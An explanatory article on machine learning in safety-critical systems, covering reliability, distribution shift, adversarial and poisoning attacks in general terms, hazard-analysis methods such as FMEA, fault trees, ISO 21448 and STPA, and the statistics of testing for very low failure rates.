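# Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems: Reliability, Adversarial Attack and Data Integrity

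## Safety-critical systems and what machine learning changes in them

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, ventilators, train brakes, chemical plants and power grid control systems. Some are extremely reliable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites airline figures for 2022 that put the fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

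Engineers are now building learned components into safety-critical systems. A learned component gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. The National Academies, which convene expert committees to advise the US government, asked one such committee how this affects safety. The committee considered only machines that act in the physical world, not chatbots, and described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two fields will have to reconcile.

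### Safety, reliability and security

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving while a person stands within its reach. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and frequent minor car crashes can both count as serious risks. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level, which is the level society accepts in a given context. Whether a system is safe therefore depends on how it is used. The tolerable risk for an aircraft in airline service differs from that for the same aircraft in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would.

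Reliability is the probability that a component does its job for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. It is different from safety, though people often confuse the two. A robot arm that repeats its programmed movement a million times without a fault is highly reliable, but if it cannot sense people, it will hit anyone in its path. A railway signal that turns red whenever a circuit breaks may fail often and delay many trains without injuring anyone. The robot arm is the more relevant example for machine learning, because a learned component can run exactly as its makers built it and still give a wrong and dangerous answer.

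Security is also distinct from safety. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A hospital infusion pump that stops and sounds an alarm at any internal fault is designed to respond safely to faults. But if it also accepts a new dose setting from anyone on the hospital network, it is insecure, and an analysis that considered only broken parts would miss the danger.

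Data integrity means that data are complete, correct and unaltered from their source to their use. An intruder can compromise it, but so can a badly calibrated thermometer or a radiologist who attaches the wrong label to a scan. Bad data can cause any system to make a bad decision, and they can also change how a learned component behaves if it is trained on them.

### What learned components do

In vehicles, machine-learning models are used mostly for perception, to turn the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of objects and their positions. A typical self-driving architecture reproduced by the National Academies has eight computer-vision components, each for a particular sensor or detection task. Their output goes to modules that merge the results and locate the vehicle on a map. Planning and control software then chooses a path and steers. These later stages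 may use machine learning or conventional software. Simpler versions of the same technology provide collision warnings and lane keeping in ordinary cars.

Hospitals use machine learning to read X-rays and other scans. They also use it to watch readings from bedside monitors and wearable devices and alert staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. In robotic surgery, according to the National Academies, machine learning mostly handles a specific part of the procedure, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments or finding the line for an incision.

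Power grids use machine learning models to forecast demand and detect faults. CISA describes small pre-trained models that run on the controllers next to industrial equipment and spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a process in a known safe state. At higher levels of control, other models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble and predict when a machine will need maintenance. Factories use models in much the same way on their own equipment. They also use vision models to inspect products and to guide robots by finding parts, working out where the robot is and coordinating its motion.

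It matters a good deal whether a component advises a person, like a model that marks a suspicious patch on a scan for a radiologist, or acts itself, like a model that triggers a car's brakes. Much equipment falls between the two. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within defined conditions, and Level 5 removes that restriction.

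For industrial plants, CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The advice is sensible, but human oversight is a weak enough safeguard that a model that only advises operators can still contribute to an injury. CISA also warns that false alarms distract operators, that operators who rely on a model may miss whatever it misses, and that they lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. Studies cited by the National Academies found that human monitoring of robots breaks down as the tasks become more complex and the number of robots grows.

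### Training data as a specification

Most of these components come from supervised learning. Designers collect a set of n examples, each an input x (say, an image) with a label y ("pedestrian"). The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, or parameters, θ; a large network has millions or billions of them. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is on one example, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to make the average loss small:

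L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

After training, engineers usually freeze the parameters, so in use the component only computes f(x) for each input. Some controllers are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts the model to collect more reward.

The formula shows two of the difficulties. First, it is an average, so rare cases have little effect on it. If one image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, a model that gets every such image wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Second, it includes only the training examples. The National Academies note that even a network with zero loss on those examples is not guaranteed to perform well on new images; mathematical bounds exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

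Designers of a conventional component write a functional specification (for example, "cut power to the arm within 50 milliseconds of the light curtain breaking"), and testers check the product against it. Nobody can write such a specification for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that depict a pedestrian. The training examples serve as the specification instead. The National Academies conclude that this specification "will always be incomplete", since no one can collect every possible combination of image and lidar reading.

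For inputs that fall between the training examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that the correct answer lies between the labels of the known inputs on either side. This assumption is hard to justify for camera data, because any two images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel and "between" is hard to define. The examples can also specify things nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Because the training set serves as the specification, a missing or misplaced label is an error in the specification rather than just a clerical one.

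### Operating domain and distribution shift

Engineers limit the problem by stating an operating domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as the types of road, weather or patient. A car might drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. Something then has to detect when the car has left that domain. Satellite positioning can show that the car is on a motorway, but checking for fog probably requires a camera and a learned component, which also makes errors.

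The National Academies at one point equate the operating domain with the conditions that the training data cover. It is better to keep the two apart, because the trouble often starts where they differ. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, and it has several causes:

- The training set leaves part of the operating domain thinly covered. A model that learned stop signs from clear photographs will struggle with signs in harsh weather.
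- The training data came from a simulator, often because real examples of a rare danger are hard to collect, and the simulation differs from the world.
- The mix of cases changes. A model from a university hospital moves to one that treats mainly veterans or rural patients, and conditions that were rare in training become common.

The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. Data can also shift while a model stays in the same place. CISA lists changes to a production process among the things that degrade a model already in service.

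A small change in conditions can be enough to make a machine-learning system perform much worse, as drone racing shows. The National Academies describe a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it. Most people would not have seen the altered track as a new task.

### The accuracy gap

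The National Academies report that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program must name the object in a photograph. That is an error rate of 3.0%, while a common requirement for a safety-critical system is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The National Academies committee judged that existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap alone.

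The conclusion holds, but the comparison is imprecise. The 97.0% figure, from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The model's single best guess was right 84.3% of the time, and later models have done better. However, many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would not affect whether a car should brake.

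The units also differ. ImageNet accuracy is a proportion of images. In aviation, where regulators have worked out the one-in-a-billion figure most fully, it is a probability per hour of flight. Multiplying the image error rate by the number of images per hour does not give the hourly probability of an accident. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at a 3% error rate, about 1,080 of them would be mislabeled. But successive pictures are nearly identical, so errors come in runs, and most would have no physical consequence. Safety depends on how often a run of errors lasts long enough, at a bad enough moment, to hurt somebody.

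Finally, the target doesn't apply to every part. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", an event that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those aboard. For a "major" condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins, the limit is about 10⁻⁵. The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The FAA states that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and it also requires that no single failure,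 however unlikely, lead to catastrophe.

A system can meet such a limit with much less reliable parts. In one of the FAA's worked cases, a backup has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the remaining component fails once in a million flight hours. Disaster requires both to fail, so its probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A learned component therefore need not reach one in a billion by itself. But if it had a hypothetical 3% chance of failing dangerously in any hour, the other safeguards could let through no more than about one in 30 million of those failures. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the failures are independent, and those of learned components may not be. Fog can obscure the view of two cameras at once, and two networks trained on the same data may both miss the same unusual object.

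The National Academies nonetheless recommend that safety engineers design around the weak component. They suggest adding radar and lidar for when the camera fails, adding fault detection, and having the component report its uncertainty so that the system can slow down or hand over control. They also call for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. The two remedies differ somewhat in aim, and designing around the component is more believable in the near term, given the committee's view that learned components will never be perfect. Showing through testing that the finished system meets its target is a separate problem.

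### Three routes to failure

Learned components can fail through ordinary error, through an attack on their inputs, or through corruption of data.

Machine learning systems can make errors without being attacked, because of gaps in the training set, rare cases, accidental correlations, distribution shift or ambiguous sensor signals. The National Academies give the hypothetical case of a factory robot that misidentifies a worker as an object to be moved.

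An attack on inputs, or evasion attack, alters what a trained model receives so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a well-known demonstration, which the National Academies reproduce, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus made the image classifier AlexNet label it an ostrich, though the two pictures look identical to the eye. The attack works because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each add up to a large change overall. The attacker can choose these changes so that together they move the image across the boundary the network has learned between buses and ostriches.

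How easily an attacker can do this depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and use them to calculate how the output responds to each pixel. Without these parameters, a black-box attacker may submit many inputs and observe the outputs, or build the attack on a similar model in the hope that it also works on the target.

Data can be corrupted before or after training. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker on a sign, the flaw is called a backdoor, and tests that do not include the trigger will not reveal it. A falsified measurement is a sensor reading or record that someone alters after training and before the model or controller uses it. This overlaps with evasion, but the typical cases differ. The doctored school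 bus exploits a peculiarity of the network and would not fool a person, whereas a false voltage reading could mislead even a flawless model or an experienced operator.

The rate at which a system fails by accident does not predict how often it will fail under attack. Engineers estimate the accidental rate by sampling the conditions the system will meet, and a dangerous input that turns up once in a billion hours may be tolerable. An attacker who finds that input can present it every time.

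## Hazard analysis: working out in advance what can go wrong

In a hazard analysis, engineers list a system's hazards before it goes into use, work out how each could arise, and decide which ones need a safeguard. The National Academies put this first among the eight steps of a functional safety assessment. The later steps, from safety requirements to testing, build on the list, so a hazard that nobody listed gets no safeguard and probably no test.

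A hypothetical factory cell shows how the main methods work. A robot arm moves heavy parts inside a fence with one opening. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams, spans the opening and should stop the arm when anything breaks a beam. A camera above the cell feeds a learned person detector that should also stop the arm. The hazard is that the arm moves while a person is within reach. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 100 people who enter, and the curtain fails to stop the arm for 1 entry in 10,000.

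### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the individual parts of a system. The US military developed it in 1949, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), and carmakers later adopted it. Analysts list each part, the ways it can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

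This works well for the light curtain. Its output relay might weld shut, so that a broken beam no longer stops the arm. A team might score that 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence (from the manufacturer's records) and 3 for detection (a daily self-test would catch it), which multiply to 54. The method also suits the camera as a piece of hardware. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses FMEA to catalogue the ways vehicle cameras fail.

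The detector is harder to assess. A team can list "misses a person" as a failure mode and give it a 9 for severity, but it has little basis for the occurrence score, which depends on posture, clothing and lighting. The detection score is just as hard to assign, because the output for a missed person is identical to the output for an empty cell. The single entry also covers a crouching technician, a visitor standing against a bright window and someone half hidden by a pallet, each of which needs a different remedy. Salay and colleagues devised a version of FMEA for classifiers, which *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models.

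Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI. Engineers designed these methods for hardware that fails randomly at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning a design flaw produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. The argument holds for the detector but not for the whole cell, where FMEA remains useful for the lenses, cables and relays that wear out. A more general weakness of FMEA is that analysts consider failures one at a time, and *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) does not credit it with capturing multiple failures or interactions between components.

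### Fault trees and shared causes

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, works backward from an accident or hazard to the events that could cause it. Analysts join these events with AND gates (all the events must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough), and break each event down in the same way until they reach basic events that need no further analysis. They then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the accident or hazard.

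For the robot cell, the top event requires the curtain to fail AND the detector to miss the person. If the two are independent, the probability per entry is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. With 5,000 entries a year, that averages one double failure every 200 years.

Without independence, the correct formula is the probability that the curtain fails, multiplied by the probability that the detector misses the person *given that the curtain has failed*. Suppose 5% of curtain failures come from dust that also blinds the camera. Dust on a light curtain usually breaks the beams and stops the arm, which is safe, but after the tenth false stop of the morning a technician may switch the curtain off. Meanwhile the same dust has settled on the lens. The sum then has two terms:

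- Dust disables both safeguards: 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶.
- The curtain fails for another reason and the detector happens to miss the person: 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 0.95 × 10⁻⁶.

The total is about six in a million, or one double failure in 34 years. Dust accounts for only 5% of curtain failures but 84% of double failures. Engineers call double failures with a shared cause like this common-cause failures. Making the detector ten times better on clean images would reduce the total by only about 14%. It would help much more to add a safeguard that dust does not affect, such as a pressure-sensitive floor or an interlock that keeps the arm still while the curtain is off. The 5% is the weak point of the calculation, since engineers usually estimate such fractions from judgement and checklists rather than measurements.

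The detector's miss rate of 1 in 100 is also an average, so the rate can be much higher in some situations. Suppose the detector recognises everyone except a technician who crouches behind a fixture once a week to clear a jam. Those 50 or so entries out of 5,000 a year account for the whole 1%. If curtain failures are independent of who enters, the total yearly risk stays the same, but the technician bears all of it and has only the curtain for protection. If technicians tend to switch the curtain off before clearing a jam, the two failures will coincide much more often than the tree predicts.

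A fault tree also treats a failure as a single event, whereas a detector produces a new result for each image. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adapts fault trees by replacing single errors with patterns of error over time, such as the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected as a car approaches it. The method starts from the vehicle's dangerous behaviour and works back to the patterns that would cause it. In the robot cell, if a person takes a second and a half to walk from the opening to the arm, and the arm needs half a second to stop, the detector can miss the person for one second without harm. At ten images a second, the safety requirement is therefore a limit on how often the detector misses more than ten images in a row when someone first enters.

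### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

When the detector overlooks the crouching technician, no part has broken and the software runs as its developers wrote it. Carmakers have a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Hazards from malfunctioning electronics fall under ISO 26262. Neither standard applies to factory robots, but the ideas in ISO 21448 carry over easily.

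Czarnecki and Kuwajima set out the standard's model of cause and effect. A system has a functional insufficiency, either a gap in its specification or a limit on its performance. A triggering condition, some feature of the situation, activates the insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if the circumstances allow it and nobody reacts in time. In the robot cell, the specification might omit people who are partly hidden. The triggering condition is a technician crouching behind the fixture, the hazardous behaviour is that the arm keeps moving, and harm follows if the technician is within reach and the curtain is off. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as switching off an irritating curtain.

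The team first describes the design and its operating domain. It identifies the hazards, rates their severity, exposure and controllability, and sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimates how likely they are to cause harm. If the risk is too high, the team changes the design or restricts its use. It then tests the system in scenarios known to be dangerous and runs other tests to find unknown ones. Monitoring continues once the system is in service.

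Hazard analysis of a learned component can lead to requirements on its training data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) considers a car that cannot predict what a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles will do. The car's specification had not mentioned hidden areas. One proposed remedy is to require that the training set contain labelled examples of such areas. For the factory, the equivalent would be images of people crouching behind fixtures.

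Dividing the analysis between the two standards can leave hazards unnoticed. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental problems such as contamination to ISO 21448. Some combinations fall under both, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. If one team analyses the curtain's electronics and another the camera's view, each may treat dust as a minor issue, and neither may notice that it disables both safeguards.

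A miss rate also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a lidar detector that meets its target in one condition still meets it in another. The robot cell would need a similar test before a miss rate measured with a clean lens could be applied to a dusty one.

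### STPA: unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what issues commands and what feedback comes back. They go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four ways, shown here for the command that stops the robot arm:

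- The controller does not give it. The detector reports an empty cell while the technician crouches inside.
- The controller gives it when stopping is itself dangerous. Cutting the power opens the gripper and drops a heavy part on someone.
- It comes too late, too early or in the wrong order. The arm has already reached the person.
- It lasts too long or ends too soon. The technician stands still, the detector loses track, and the arm starts again.

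For each of these, the analysts look for causes and write requirements to prevent them. The diagram includes people, so an analyst should come across the technician who switches off the curtain, and may ask why the controller lets the arm run in that state. The loop diagram also makes it natural to ask what happens when the detector gives a wrong output while working normally. However, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood. It might reveal the dust problem but would not produce the figure of six in a million.

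The control diagram usually shows the learned component as a single box, which hides the reasons for its errors. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled development as well as operation, though a detector may well miss crouching people because nobody labelled any. Their extended method, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the diagram and examines the network layer by layer. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. The unsafe actions they found included a developer writing an incomplete reward function and a network layer discarding useful detail because its settings were too coarse.

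Adding the developers is a clear improvement. The layer-by-layer part is less convincing, because the causes found this way, such as poor generalisation and sparse rewards, could apply to almost any network of this type, and remedies like more varied training data are already common practice.

### Adding an attacker

So far we have considered only accidental failures in the robot cell. If somebody enters wearing a printed pattern that hides them from the detector, its miss rate for that entry is 100%, and the chance of a double failure rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to switch off the curtain and freeze the camera image, both safeguards are certain to fail together. In the fault tree, the stolen password is a single event that leads directly to the top, as dust was. But the frequency of attacks is harder to estimate than that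 of dust, and an attacker can wait until someone is standing next to the arm.

Security engineers therefore tend to rate how difficult an attack is. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, calls for a threat analysis and risk assessment. The team lists the assets to protect, such as the camera feed and the curtain's settings, and the damage that tampering would cause. It traces the paths an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The team then rates each risk by combining the attack's feasibility with the severity of the damage, and decides how to handle that risk.

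This changes how the tree is calculated. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent random failures, but it adds up an attacker's effort, and at an OR gate the attacker can choose the branch that takes the least effort. Suppose an attacker needs 14 days to learn how to fool the detector and one day to disable the curtain at its cabinet, 15 days in total, but only three days to steal the password. Making the detector twice as hard to fool would not make the easiest attack any harder, and neither would adding a second camera on the same network account. Better password security would help, but only until stealing the password takes longer than the 15-day route.

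In STPA-Sec, the security form of STPA, analysts use the same control diagram but ask how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe command. For instance, an intruder might make the arm restart too soon by replaying a recording of the empty cell. Five of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues reviewed considered security alongside safety. Khlaaf cautions against relying on threat analysis alone, since it is meant to protect the system rather than its surroundings, and an analyst who looked only for intruders could miss the case of the crouching technician.

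The results also depend heavily on the analysts' assumptions. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) followed two industrial teams as they analysed threats, and found that assumptions were important both for finding high-priority threats and for reducing the number of threats. In the robot cell, assuming that only staff can reach the control network would remove the password attack from the analysis.

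### How the methods compare

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran the most careful comparison. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, who analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system. None of the systems had a learned component. The averages were as follows:

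| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA did best and took longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, which suggests a share of all the requirements there were to find, but they divided by the number of requirements that the groups reported. The three figures also add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counted duplicates separately. The figures show how much each method produced, but not what all three missed. Each method also had only three group results, all from students with little experience of safety analysis.

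Leveson and colleagues reported that STPA found hazards in an aircraft wheel brake that the standard aviation process had omitted, but they developed STPA and so were not neutral. Qi and colleagues also assessed their own method, rating DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA "partial". They used no independent analysts and gave no count of the hazards each method found.

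A study of a hospital robot shows more clearly what different methods contribute. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed prototype that holds a patient in position for a breast X-ray and uses thermal cameras to estimate the patient's posture. They used STPA and SHARD, a method in which analysts take each step and ask what would happen if it were omitted, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the state of the system, rather than from broken parts. The team added eight safety requirements, three from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both. STPA alone led to the requirement that the robot show when an automated judgement, such as a posture estimate, is still provisional, while a minimum settling time after a patient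 moves came only from SHARD.

Practitioners in mining saw less difference between methods. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. They applied four methods, including a form of FMEA and STPA, to driverless haul trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely operated coal plant. All four methods produced similar information, and the researchers concluded that no single one was enough. But the agenda had the same people use the methods one after another, in a fixed order and with about 75 minutes for each, so ideas could easily carry over from one method to the next, which would make the methods look more alike than they are.

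There is little evidence on whether different analysts would reach the same results for a learned component. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator, one person led all six analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that the control diagram varies with the analyst's perspective and affects every later step, but it did not test how far analysts agree. Elsewhere, human-factors researchers have found only weak to moderate consistency even when the same people repeat an STPA.

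### Hazards missing from the list

None of these methods can show that the list of hazards is complete, but the overlap between two analyses gives a rough idea of how much may be missing. In the mammography study, SHARD and STPA each led to five of the new requirements, and two were the same, so the team found eight in all. STPA therefore led to two-fifths of the requirements found with SHARD. If the methods worked independently, it presumably also led to two-fifths of all the requirements there were to find, which implies a total of 12 or 13. However, the numbers are small and the methods were not independent, since the same team used both and each method favours certain kinds of problem. The estimate also leaves out anything that neither method could have revealed.

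Learned components make the gap harder to close because they often work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new things keep appearing. A system can encounter an unfamiliar object or vehicle without leaving its operating domain. It could try to detect new objects, but a network learns only the features its training task required, so it may represent a new object just like a familiar one.

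ISO 21448 at least has a separate category for scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. Developers can search for them in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and flags any in which the robot breaks a safety limit. Each discovery makes one more scenario known, but a search may stop finding new ones only because it has reached the limits of the simulator. The standard therefore allows for some dangerous scenarios to remain undiscovered. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers have to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low, and then keep monitoring the system in service. Showing that the risk is low requires an estimate of how often the system would encounter something nobody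 thought of, which hazard analysis cannot provide.

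## Statistical theory: how much testing a low failure rate needs

Engineers can estimate how often a system fails, without knowing why, by running it many times and counting the failures. The count includes failures caused by hazards that nobody listed, as long as those hazards come up during the test. Very low failure rates are hard to estimate this way because they require so many runs.

### The 3/p rule

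Suppose a component fails with probability p each time it is used, independently of the other times. The probability that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test is good evidence only if a bad component would be unlikely to pass it, and engineers often take "unlikely" to mean 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. To show that the person detector in the robot cell misses fewer than 1 in 100 people, a tester needs 299 entries without a miss. For 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000.

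Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a component with a failure probability of p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that a passing component's failure probability is below p. That chance also depends on how likely such a low failure probability was before the test.

For equipment that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of uses. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running side by side.

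### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a permitted one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a stricter limit than one in a billion per hour. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten computers.

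Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. The first was reliability growth modelling, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They took data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the first six bugs were fixed. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the flight computer's target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. This matches the earlier figure by coincidence.

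The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a month, since a tester can run centuries of inputs in days. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its processing power to keep up, which leaves little capacity to speed up the test. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability they should assign to it running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will last another thousand. To give even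 odds that it will last another billion hours, they would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its past projects, the same kind of observer gives the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

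Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

These results set no fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that other authors had wrongly credited them with a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Showing that a reactor shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible if engineers can simulate the demands realistically. The same arithmetic applies to learned components, since it depends only on how often a system fails, not on how it was built.

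### The 275-million-mile calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the formula shows that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026 (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*), so 275 million miles is now feasible for a large operator.

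But 275 million miles is a minimum, and a car 20% safer than human drivers would usually fail the test. It would cause 2.4 deaths on average over that distance, and would have only a 9% chance of causing none. A car would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed for a test that allows deaths. A company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer, or 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance.

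*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection makes little difference here, because the car would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, and an exact calculation raises the distance only to 5.1 billion. The 275-million-mile figure does not rely on the normal distribution.

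A single death during the test raises the requirement sharply. The tester now needs a distance at which a car with failure rate p would cause *one or no* deaths only 5% of the time. If m is the expected number of deaths, n × p, then the condition is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74 instead of 3. The same reasoning covers larger numbers:

| Deaths during the test | Trials needed | Miles needed to match the 2013 US rate |
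|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 578 million |
| 10 | 16.96/p | 1.56 billion |

These figures apply only if the tester chooses the row in advance. Suppose a company plans a test that allows no deaths, records one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles. A car no better than human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

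### Three assumptions

The calculations assume that trials are independent, that test conditions match those of actual use, and that the system does not change.

Successive camera images are often not independent, because they are so similar. Suppose 200 people enter the robot cell and the detector processes 15 images of each, making 3,000 images without a miss. If the images were independent, they would support a miss rate below 0.1%. If the detector tends to see or miss a person in all 15 images alike, the tester has only 200 independent trials, which support a miss rate below 1.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

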